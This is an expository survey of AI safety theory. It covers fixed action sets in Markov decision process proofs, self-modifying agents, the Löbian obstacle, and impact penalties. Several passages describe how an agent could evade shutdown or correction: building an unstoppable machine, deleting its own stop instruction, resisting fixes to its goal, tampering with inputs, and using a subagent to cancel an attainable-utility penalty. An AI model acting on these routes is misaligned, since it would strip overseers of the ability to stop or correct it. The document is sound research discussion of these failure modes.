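# Fixed action sets in AI safety proofs: what happens when an agent can rewrite itself or build other agents

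## What does a fixed action set leave out?

A safety proof about an artificial agent begins with a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings. The model includes a list of the things the agent can do at each step, called the action set and written A. In many such proofs, A contains only a few simple actions, such as moving left, moving right, pressing a button, or doing nothing. The action set in these proofs is also *fixed*, meaning that no action or sequence of actions changes the agent's policy (the rule by which it picks an action in each situation), changes its goal, or creates another agent.

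A program that can write and run code can in principle go beyond a fixed action set by editing its own files or starting a second program, and a guarantee proved for that set may then no longer hold. This could undermine three kinds of guarantee. *Low impact* means that the agent does its task while changing little else, relative to a baseline such as the agent having done nothing. One method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises the agent for changing how much reward it could collect under other goals. *Corrigibility* means that the agent does not resist shutdown or correction by authorised people, and researchers have tried to define it as a list of formal requirements. *Myopia* means that the agent optimises only for reward in the current step or episode, which should give it no reason to pursue long-term schemes.

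### The Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states. A state describes everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next.
- A, the action set.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward: a number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s.
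- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times its face value. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally.

A policy, written π, picks an action in each state. Two functions measure how well it does. The value Vπ(s) is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π. The value Qπ(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and follows π only after that:

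Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · Vπ(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and its values, written V∗ and Q∗, satisfy

V∗(s) = max Q∗(s, a), with the maximum over all actions a in A.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used this model for a set of small test environments, each a board of at most ten by ten cells with A = {left, right, up, down}. One environment tests shutdown. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 per step. Its path crosses a tile that, half the time, halts it for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere on the board disables the tile, but reaching it requires a detour. An agent that maximises reward presses the button, although the designers want an agent that doesn't. The test therefore covers evading shutdown by disabling the switch.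 It can't cover evading shutdown by building a second agent, because no sequence of moves on this board creates one.

### How far a theorem over A reaches

Safety theorems in this setting are of roughly two kinds. Some show that a property X holds for every policy over A. Others cover only the optimal policy, meaning the best of the policies over A. Both kinds hold only for the A and T they assume. If a modeller adds an action, new policies become possible, and one of them may violate X or replace the old optimum. The same can happen without a new action if the modeller corrects T to include an effect of an existing action that the first version left out.

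If a theorem covers every policy that a large action set allows, it also holds for any smaller set inside it, because the smaller set only removes policies. For example, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) grants the agent an unlimited ability to modify itself, because worst-case results for such an agent also hold for agents with less ability. *Self-modification* here means a change that an agent makes to its own policy, goal or program. A proof for a fixed action set starts from the agent with the fewest options, so its result does not automatically extend to agents with more.

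Jiang (2019) pointed out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that the same problem can be formulated in several ways, depending on which processing steps count as part of the agent, and that the value functions V and Q differ between these formulations. Any guarantee stated in terms of V or Q therefore depends on which formulation the modeller chooses.

### An illustration: the button and the machine

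In an invented example, a worker-agent has ten days ahead of it. Each day it can "work", which makes 1 unit of a product, or "wait", which makes none. Its reward is 1 per unit, with no discounting. At the end of day 2, someone presses a button that stops the agent permanently.

When A = {work, wait}, it is easy to prove that under every policy, nothing is made after the press. After the press, the agent is in a stopped state, where neither action produces anything or lets the agent leave, and the agent is the only source of units. The best possible total is 2.

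Now suppose the agent has a third action, "build", which takes one day of its work and creates a machine. From the next day on, the machine makes 1 unit a day, and the button has no effect on it. There are parts for only one machine.

| Days 1 and 2 | Units from the agent | Units from the machine | Total | Of these, after the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work, work | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| work, build | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
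| build, work | 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Building on day 1 yields 10 units, five times the old optimum, and the theorem is now false. The proof fails at its second step, the claim that the agent is the only source of units. That claim was always true when the agent had only two actions, so a modeller would be unlikely to write it down.

The agent in the example never resists the button. It stops on day 2 as designed, so the narrower theorem, "the agent makes nothing after the press", still holds when the new action is added. Whoever installed the button presumably wanted the broader theorem. If the button also stopped the machine, building it on day 1 would yield 2 units in total, the same as plain work, and the agent would have no reason to prefer building. All 8 extra units come from the machine continuing to work after the press. An agent that only counts units will therefore favour a machine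 without an off-switch, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning off-switches.

Discounting can change which choice is better. If each later day counts γ times as much as the day before, building first is worth 2γ + γ² + … + γ⁹, against 1 + γ for two days of work, so building is worth more only when γ exceeds a threshold just above one half. A sufficiently short-sighted agent therefore does not build the machine. This makes myopia attractive as a safety property, provided that the agent stays short-sighted.

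The machine is a crude example of a *subagent*, a separate decision-making process that an agent builds or starts and that acts alongside it. The agent could have reached a similar result through self-modification, by deleting the part of its own program that checks the button. A *successor* is an agent that takes over from the one that created it, as the machine in effect does from day 3. A self-modified agent counts as its own successor.

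### Three forms of the omission

"The model has a fixed action set" can describe three different situations, and they call for different repairs.

In the simplest case, no action in A has the effect in question, as when the two-action model leaves out "build". The modeller can add the missing action and try the proof again.

A fixed action set can also leave the agent outside the modelled world. The states in S describe the environment, and π is a rule for acting on them. No transition can alter π, or the goal that π serves, because neither is part of any state. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) says that in the standard setup, actions affect only the environment, and the agent itself changes only indirectly, through what it perceives. It calls this unrealistic for a physical agent with versatile actuators, which can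 usually find some way to damage its own internals or reprogram itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes the same objection about hardware, which the framework leaves out even though an agent might modify it to gain computing power. To fix this, the modeller has to bring the policy into the model, not just add one more action to the list. Everitt and colleagues, for example, let each action also select the policy for the next step. If the agent can select only its present policy, their model reduces to the ordinary one, so a fixed action set is the special case in which the agent has no choice about its future self.

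Some authors state this assumption in the theorem, so a reader can ask whether a given system meets it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains a proposition that a certain optimal agent will not choose to modify itself. One of its conditions is that the environment has access to the agent only through observations and actions. Often the condition is only implicit in the choice of model.

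In the remaining form, which is the hardest to spot, a sequence of ordinary actions could create a new agent or rewrite the existing one, but the analysis never considers such sequences. A robot arm whose actions are small joint movements might assemble another arm. An agent whose actions are typed characters might write a program. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by submitting strings such as "Knight F3" through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a string that resets the agent's utility function to a constant 1, after which the agent has a perfect score whatever happens on the board. That string was in the action set even before anyone noticed the bug.

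*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a small example of this too. On one board, a gold coin gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, and a flask of whisky on the way gives 5. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves at random most of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. The moves are still left, right, up and down. This board and the shutdown board have the same A but differ in T, so the names of the actions don't show whether an action set is fixed.

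The whisky also breaks an assumption in some learning algorithms. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates what the best policy would earn, assuming the agent can follow it. After the whisky, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold, so Q-learning counts the drink as 5 extra points, even though the agent can no longer walk straight. Sarsa, a related method, learns from what the agent actually does, so its estimates include the damage. Leike and colleagues noted in 2017 that theorists had studied direct self-modification with predictable results, but had mostly not studied self-modification through actions in the environment whose effects are unknown at the start. A program with general-purpose tools is closest to the second case.

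### Agents outside and inside their world

All three forms have a common root, and the clearest account of it is informal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can reach his brain, so he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. His action set is the set of buttons on the controller, which is fixed in the strict sense.

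Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same material, so anything that can alter matter can alter her. She can make tools, make successors or change how she thinks. She may also start other goal-directed processes inside her own reasoning, on purpose or by accident. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, Emmy gives a sub-agent the task of making money as a step towards saving the world. Because money is the sub-agent's only goal, it might propose plans that wreck the world to make more.

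"Embedded Agency" calls agents like Alexei "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from their environment. It argues that for Emmy, building a successor that shares her goals is not deeply different from keeping her own goals the same over time, since her future self is just another part of the environment. The argument seems right, and it explains why self-modification and subagents belong in one discussion although they look like different actions. In the button example, building the machine and deleting the button-check both let the work continue after a press that was supposed to end it.

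The dualistic picture persists. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team led by Google, describes the standard theory of reinforcement learning as treating policies as separate from the world they inhabit. Alternatives have existed for years. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) presents a model in which the environment performs all of the agent's computations, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as an automaton that runs inside its environment and whose limited internal memory restricts what it can do. Meulemans and colleagues have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, but they do this to explain cooperation between similar agents. A better model of embedded agents does not by itself supply a theorem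 about impact or shutdown.

### Why modellers accept the omission

Researchers fix the action set mostly because it makes the proofs work. With finite S and A and γ below 1, the equations for V∗ and Q∗ have exactly one solution, and a proof can proceed by comparing a handful of actions in each state. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, keeps the full action set available in every state to simplify the setup, but acknowledges that a real agent would be embedded in its environment. Proofs are harder without the separation between agent and environment. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete hypothesis about that world, which alone undoes several theoretical guarantees. Everitt and colleagues ran into a set-theoretic problem. If every policy could choose freely among all policies, the set of policies would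 have to be larger than itself, so in their model some policies must remain out of reach.

A fixed action set is also often an accurate description of a system. A program that can only move a marker around a ten-by-ten board has no way to build anything. But Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent becomes more likely to discover how to modify itself as its general intelligence increases, so the assumption is safest for the systems that least need a guarantee. Leike and colleagues present their boards as minimal checks because an algorithm that fails on them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments. That is a sound use of a simple model, but passing the checks gives much less reason to think an algorithm is safe in those environments.

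## When does an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goal?

In 2008, Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for expecting an agent to keep its goal. An agent compares its options by how well each one serves its current goal. If it gave itself a different goal, its future self would work towards that instead, and less of what it wants now would come about, so it chooses not to. An agent is *reflectively stable* in a feature if it would not change that feature even if it could. Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system is reflectively stable in its goal. If he was right, adding self-modification to the action set is less dangerous than it looks, at least when the original goal is a good one.

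The argument assumes that the agent foresees how its modified self will behave and scores that future with its current goal. Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems and found that it fails if either assumption is false.

### Actions that select the next policy

In their model, an action is a pair (ǎ, p), where the *world action* ǎ affects the environment and p is the name of the agent's next policy, chosen from a set P. A natural choice for P is the set of all computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy.

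An agent with four world actions and a thousand names in P has 4,000 actions. If P holds only the name of its present policy, the agent has four actions and is the standard agent with a fixed action set. The model covers only self-modification, because one policy acts at each step. A subagent working alongside the agent would have to be modeled as part of the environment, as an effect of some world action.

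The paper also has a version in which the action selects the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for it. The utility function replaces the reward and gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. Choosing a utility function is no more restrictive than choosing a policy, because any policy is optimal for the utility function that scores 1 when the latest action matches the policy and 0 otherwise.

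Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy maps the whole history to an action, so a Q-learning agent whose behaviour changes with experience still follows a single policy. But a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock has modified itself.

The agent in the model can make any modification at any time, and it knows exactly what each one will do. The agent that drank whisky in the gridworld lacked that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues say that an important next step for the theory is the more general case, in which an agent has to learn which of its actions modify it.

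### Three ways to value the future

Whoever defines the value function of a self-modifying agent must make two choices. The first is whether the agent evaluates a future step with its current utility function or with the one it will have by then. The second is whether it predicts that step assuming it still follows its current policy or assuming it follows the newly selected one.

Let h be the history so far and h′ the history one step later. Let u be the present utility function and u′ the one that action a selects. Let π be the policy under evaluation and π′ the policy that a selects. E stands for the expected value under the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

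- A *hedonistic* agent scores each moment with the utility function it will have at that moment: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γ · Vπ(h′)].
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and predicts the future as if its policy could not change: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · Vπ(h′)].
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts the future with the policy it is about to adopt: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · Vπ′(h′)].

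A hypothetical agent makes paperclips, and its utility function counts them. (Scores go above 1 here to keep the numbers simple.) The agent expects to make 10 clips, then discovers that it can adopt a utility function that scores every outcome 100. After the change, nothing it did could raise its score, so we assume it would make no clips.

| Option | Clips made | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
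|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt "everything scores 100" | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent accepts the new goal because 100 is more than 10. The realistic agent refuses because it predicts that accepting would lead to 0 clips, and it still judges outcomes by the number of clips. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep making clips, so it predicts 10 either way and has no reason to prefer either option.

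The paper proves a general result for each kind of agent. If the goals available to the hedonistic agent include one that scores everything 1, then adopting that goal at every step is optimal from any history, whatever else the agent does. This policy has value 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. The chess agent that resets its utility function to a constant 1 is hedonistic in this sense. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each of these happens.

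The result for ignorant agents assumes *modification-independence*. A function is modification-independent if it has the same output for any two histories that differ only in which self-modifications took place. If the utility function and all available policies have this property, then changing which self-modification is made at some step doesn't change the agent's ignorant value, so some of its optimal policies wreck it. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents designed on the dualistic assumption that actions can't affect the agent itself are typically ignorant. An agent designed for a fixed action set can therefore damage itself by accident if the set turns out not to be fixed, because its predictions leave out the damage.

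For the realistic agent, the theorem assumes that the initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function and that the agent's beliefs and utility function are modification-independent. Under these assumptions, the policy in use at every later step picks an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have picked.

The proof goes by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a replacement policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the replacement has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy. An optimal agent won't choose it, so the next policy is optimal too. A realistic chess agent therefore doesn't change its utility function even if it finds the bug.

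The theorem covers only the course of events that the agent's actions produce, so a replacement policy may behave terribly in situations the agent never reaches. The theorem also does not cover what the agent does to its inputs. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win, because this changes the evidence the utility function receives and leaves the function intact.

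### Hibbard's proposition

Bill Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, too, a policy returns an action and the policy to use next. He showed that an agent that picks the best such pair will always keep its current policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment has no access to the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defended the last condition by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain.

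The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some replacement were strictly better than the present policy. Then it would also be strictly better one step later, after at least one possible observation. But at that step the present policy already picks the best available combination of action and successor, so no replacement can be strictly better. Hibbard concluded that the agent will modify neither its utility function nor its discounting. The constant discount factor matters because, under other ways of discounting, an agent can disagree with its later self about what is worth waiting for.

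Hibbard's result depends heavily on the condition about strict improvement. As Everitt and colleagues point out, he established only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself alone, which is true even of ignorant agents. The ignorant paperclip agent, whose two options are both worth 10, would keep its goal if it broke ties in favour of staying the same. The theorem for realistic agents doesn't rely on a tie-breaking rule and covers every optimal policy, so it is more useful for safety, where the aim is to show that nothing can go wrong. Hibbard warned that there can be no guarantee for a physical agent, which may make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting its implementation.

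### What goal preservation leaves unprotected

Suppose the paperclip agent's program contains a line that makes it stop when an operator tells it to. The agent expects to make 10 clips before it is stopped, or 15 if it deletes the line. A realistic agent deletes the line because 15 is more than 10. Its goal hasn't changed, so goal preservation has worked. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the initial policy is already optimal for the utility function, and a policy that obeys the line isn't optimal for an agent that counts only clips.

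Goal preservation protects only what the agent's utility function gives weight to. A designer may instead have put a safety property in the action set, by leaving out a dangerous action, or in the training procedure, by rewarding careful behaviour. If the utility function gives that property no weight, a realistic agent is at best indifferent to it and will remove it whenever doing so increases expected utility.

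Everitt and colleagues list some cases of this among the limits of their result. Designers often make a learning agent take occasional random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Random actions typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Designers may also intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want. But a realistic agent scores the future with its current function, so it has a reason to switch the learning off. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. All three cases follow from the reasoning that makes the paperclip agent refuse the perfect score.

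One remedy is to write the missing property into the utility function, for example by penalizing every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues object that some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster without changing what it does, and that it may be hard to allow only the useful ones. Designers can also include the reward function in the model of the world, as Koen Holtman has done, so that a proof has to account for the agent's power over that function.

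### How small errors add up

These theorems are all about perfect optimisers. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak asked what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect. Their *ε-optimiser* picks actions whose value is at most ε below the best available. They measured the damage at a later step t from the standpoint of someone living at that step, without discounting it for the wait. Since the agent earns between 0 and 1 per step, the most it can lose from any point onward is 1/(1 − γ). They proved that for a self-modifying agent that starts out as an ε-optimiser, the expected loss at step t is at most

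min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

The agent discounts future losses, so a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at step 1. The agent tolerates a total loss of ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε / γᵗ⁻¹. This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

Their construction showing that the bound is nearly exact has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and a chain of policies, each of which selects the next. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first 44 policies take the good action and all the later ones take the bad action. Measured from step 1, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. Measured from step 45, the loss is 10, the largest possible. Heavier discounting shortens the time for which the guarantee is useful. At γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the bound reaches its maximum of 2 by step 6. Short-sightedness is therefore a drawback here,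 although it kept the worker-agent in the earlier example from building its machine.

An agent that can't modify itself could also behave well 44 times and badly ever after, if its fixed policy counted its steps. The paper finds a contrast between the two kinds of agent because it requires an ordinary ε-optimiser's error to be at most ε in every situation, but applies that limit to a self-modifying one only at the start. This seems a fair way to model the problem, since testing the original agent doesn't test its replacements.

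Errors in what the agent knows do not build up in this way. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. If the probabilities it assigns to observations are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, and a similar constant limit applies if the agent discounts too steeply. A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong knowledge rejects every successor that looks worse by that knowledge, so its errors do not grow.

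Setting ε = 0 recovers the theorem on realistic agents, with a simpler proof. Tětek and colleagues also point out that the equality holds with probability 1, not for every sequence of observations as Everitt and colleagues claimed. Both papers assume that the agent gives each possible observation positive probability, so the distinction shouldn't matter for any finite history.

The exponential bound is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way. They leave open what happens if large errors are rare rather than impossible. Their model has no operators who could correct the agent, and they offer the result as a reason for more research on corrigibility.

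### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wants to keep its goal may be unable to tell whether a given rewrite would preserve it. The realistic agent in the theorem knows the value of every policy it might adopt, but a real agent would have to work out whether a proposed successor, perhaps a faster or cleverer program, will keep serving the goal.

One strict answer is to require a proof before each rewrite. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. The coding agents that now edit their own programs rely on tests instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a basic difficulty with proof-based agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent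 *tiles* if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, which contains arithmetic and a description of the agent's world. The agent takes an action only if it proves in T that the action is safe for its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. To approve the successor, the agent has to reason as follows.

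1. The successor acts only when it has a proof. So whenever it takes some action b, there is a proof in T of the sentence "if the successor does b, the goal is safe". Call this sentence φ.
2. The agent can't go through the successor's actions one by one and find each proof itself. If it could, it would have no need of a cleverer successor.
3. It therefore needs a general step from "T proves φ" to "φ is true". Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent has to prove □φ → φ, inside T, for every φ of this kind.
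4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. If T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

The agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs only when T already proves their conclusions. Adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ makes T inconsistent. If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1, and from this contradiction it can prove anything, including that any successor is safe.

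The proof of Löb's theorem is short. A technique of Gödel's yields a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, since a system of this strength can verify its own proofs, and so it proves φ. T can carry out this argument itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Chaining the two gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, then □ψ, and finally φ.

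Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, described a dilemma for agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that trusts its own reasoning too much becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one that trusts it too little can't approve even obviously good ones. The dilemma doesn't depend on what the goal is or how firmly the agent holds it.

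### Partial ways round

The simplest way around the obstacle is to make the successor weaker. A system T can prove that a weaker system T′ is reliable, so an agent that uses T can approve a successor that uses T′. Each successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so after enough generations little reasoning power is left.

Restricting the environment also helps an agent keep its goal. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that he and Fallenstein had found proof-based agents that can approve similar successors if they can prove certain basic facts about their environment. He then shows that causal graphs (networks of variables in which some influence others) with a specific structure meet this condition. The result doesn't cover agents that can't characterise their environment in this way.

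Another way around the problem is for the agent to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to show this for agents that maximise expected utility in *Understanding Trust* (2025). By their definition, an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other self. They take the agent's list of actions as given and mark some of them as self-modifying.

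They first had to choose a decision rule, because some agents have a reason to rewrite their decision rule even when their goal is secure. In a standard puzzle, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides after seeing the coin will refuse. Before the flip, that agent would want to rewrite itself to pay, even though its goal of getting money stays the same. The theorem on realistic agents doesn't cover this case because it assumes modification-independence, which excludes predictors that respond to the agent's policy.

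Demski and colleagues therefore used *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything about its situation. If the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, and utility depends only on outward behaviour, it is easy to show that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically from the outside and modifies nothing, so the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in advance, which leaves no later self for it to trust.

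A more realistic updateless agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red now. It would gain by rewriting itself into an agent that plans both presses together.

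Demski and colleagues' main theorem for this kind of agent needs five assumptions, two of which are especially demanding. The first is that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and doesn't trigger further modifications. The second is that the agent values its future best choice at least as highly as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present their results as sketches and expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in better theorems. A learning agent can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good one, because it never sees all the consequences.

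A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the chess-move assumption by allowing the agent's estimate of its future choice to be wrong by up to ε. The error in the conclusion is no larger, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. For the agent to eventually trust itself fully, the error must shrink to zero as it learns, uniformly across all the self-modifications open to it. This condition is hard to meet for an agent that can write arbitrary programs, because there will always be rewrites it has no experience with.

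## How can a subagent cancel an attainable-utility penalty?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Because the penalty is part of the reward, an agent that keeps its goal should also keep the penalty. However, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that an agent can often escape the penalty by building a second agent. The penalty measures the original agent's power, so the subagent can become powerful without increasing the penalty.

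### The penalty

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that the designer has probably written down the wrong reward function and will want to correct it later. The correction will come too late if the agent has already broken something irreplaceable. The designer doesn't know the correct reward function, but an action that ruins the agent's ability to pursue it would usually ruin its ability to pursue many others too. For example, a factory robot that spills paint sets back every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

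The designer supplies a main reward function, R₀, and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary function R, Q_R(s, a) is the optimal value Q∗(s, a) with R as the reward, or in other words how much of R the agent could still collect after taking action a. The action set also contains a special action, ∅, which means doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

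with the sum running over all the auxiliary functions. The agent maximises

R₀(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where SCALE(s) is the sum of the Q_R(s, ∅) and λ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, each worth 10 after doing nothing, and some action would raise one to 12 and lower the other to 7. Then PENALTY is 2 + 3 = 5 and SCALE is 20. At λ = 0.67, the setting in most of the paper's experiments, the action costs the agent about 0.17.

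The absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent gets better at the correct goal. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of shutdown. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue anything, so hiding from its operators increases its attainable utility compared with doing nothing. If only losses counted, hiding would not be penalized. Penalizing gains should also stop the agent from accumulating power in general, but subagents defeat this half of the penalty.

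### Five small boards

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five gridworlds with A = {up, down, left, right, ∅}. On each board the agent could do something the designers didn't want:

- push a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it
- bump into a human who is pacing back and forth
- disable its off-switch
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt
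- block a pallet on its way to a human.

Completing the task was worth 1, and the side effect subtracted 2 from a score that the agent didn't observe. The experimenters drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random.

An AUP agent that planned with a perfect model of the board got the best outcome on all five boards. On the off-switch board, this meant accepting shutdown and leaving the task unfinished. An ordinary Q-learning agent passed two boards. An agent with a different penalty, *relative reachability*, which penalizes making states of the world harder to reach, passed three. A version of AUP that learned without a model passed all but the off-switch board.

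As few as five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects, even though they contain no information about crates or vases. This is good evidence that unrelated goals tend to require the same things. But the agent cannot make a subagent on these boards, so the result is not evidence about subagents.

The paper also proves that Q-learning on the penalised reward converges with probability 1, provided that S and A are finite, A contains ∅, and γ is below 1. The theorem still holds if a "build" action is added, as long as the enlarged model meets these conditions. The agent then learns stable values for more actions, and building may be the best of them. The theorem never covered the informal inference that an agent with a small penalty has little effect on the world, and that inference fails here.

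### What the agent compares itself with

Every impact penalty needs a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines and found that two can give the agent bad incentives.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry human. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with two of the three penalties tested took the dish off the belt.

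The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the human from eating dinner, since the human would have eaten it anyway. But an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt has a reason to put the vase back on the belt afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

The PENALTY formula uses the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. With this baseline, the penalty counts each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

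Comparing only one step can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it on the first changes its attainable utility by only 1. If the comparison were with actually being off, the change would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiments' γ of 0.996.

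The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which compares the predicted result of taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps with that of doing nothing throughout. In the off-switch case, the agent is still on at the end of one branch and off at the end of the other, so the full penalty applies. The AUP agent that passed all five boards used rollouts.

### A subagent that is free to have

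Armstrong separates the penalty for having a subagent from the penalty for assembling one. To isolate the first, he assumes that a single action, "build", produces a finished subagent. He uses the stepwise baseline without rollouts.

On its first turn, the subagent checks whether its maker has switched to optimally pursuing one of the auxiliary functions R. If so, the subagent dismantles itself. Otherwise, it pursues the main goal, R₀, from then on.

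1. By definition, Q_R(s, build) is what the maker would collect for R if it built the subagent and then pursued R.
2. In that case the subagent dismantles itself. The maker is left where it would have been after doing nothing for a turn.
3. So Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅) for every auxiliary function, and PENALTY(s, build) = 0.
4. From then on, the maker always chooses ∅. Both terms in the penalty are then the same number, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

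The maker never pursues R, so the subagent never dismantles itself. The penalty depends entirely on what would happen if the maker did pursue R, and the maker has programmed the subagent to be harmless in exactly that case.

The last step applies to any penalty that measures a distance between the present state and a stepwise baseline, not only to attainable-utility penalties. Such a penalty is zero when the agent does nothing, because the two states are then identical. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure that uses this baseline, at least in a deterministic world.

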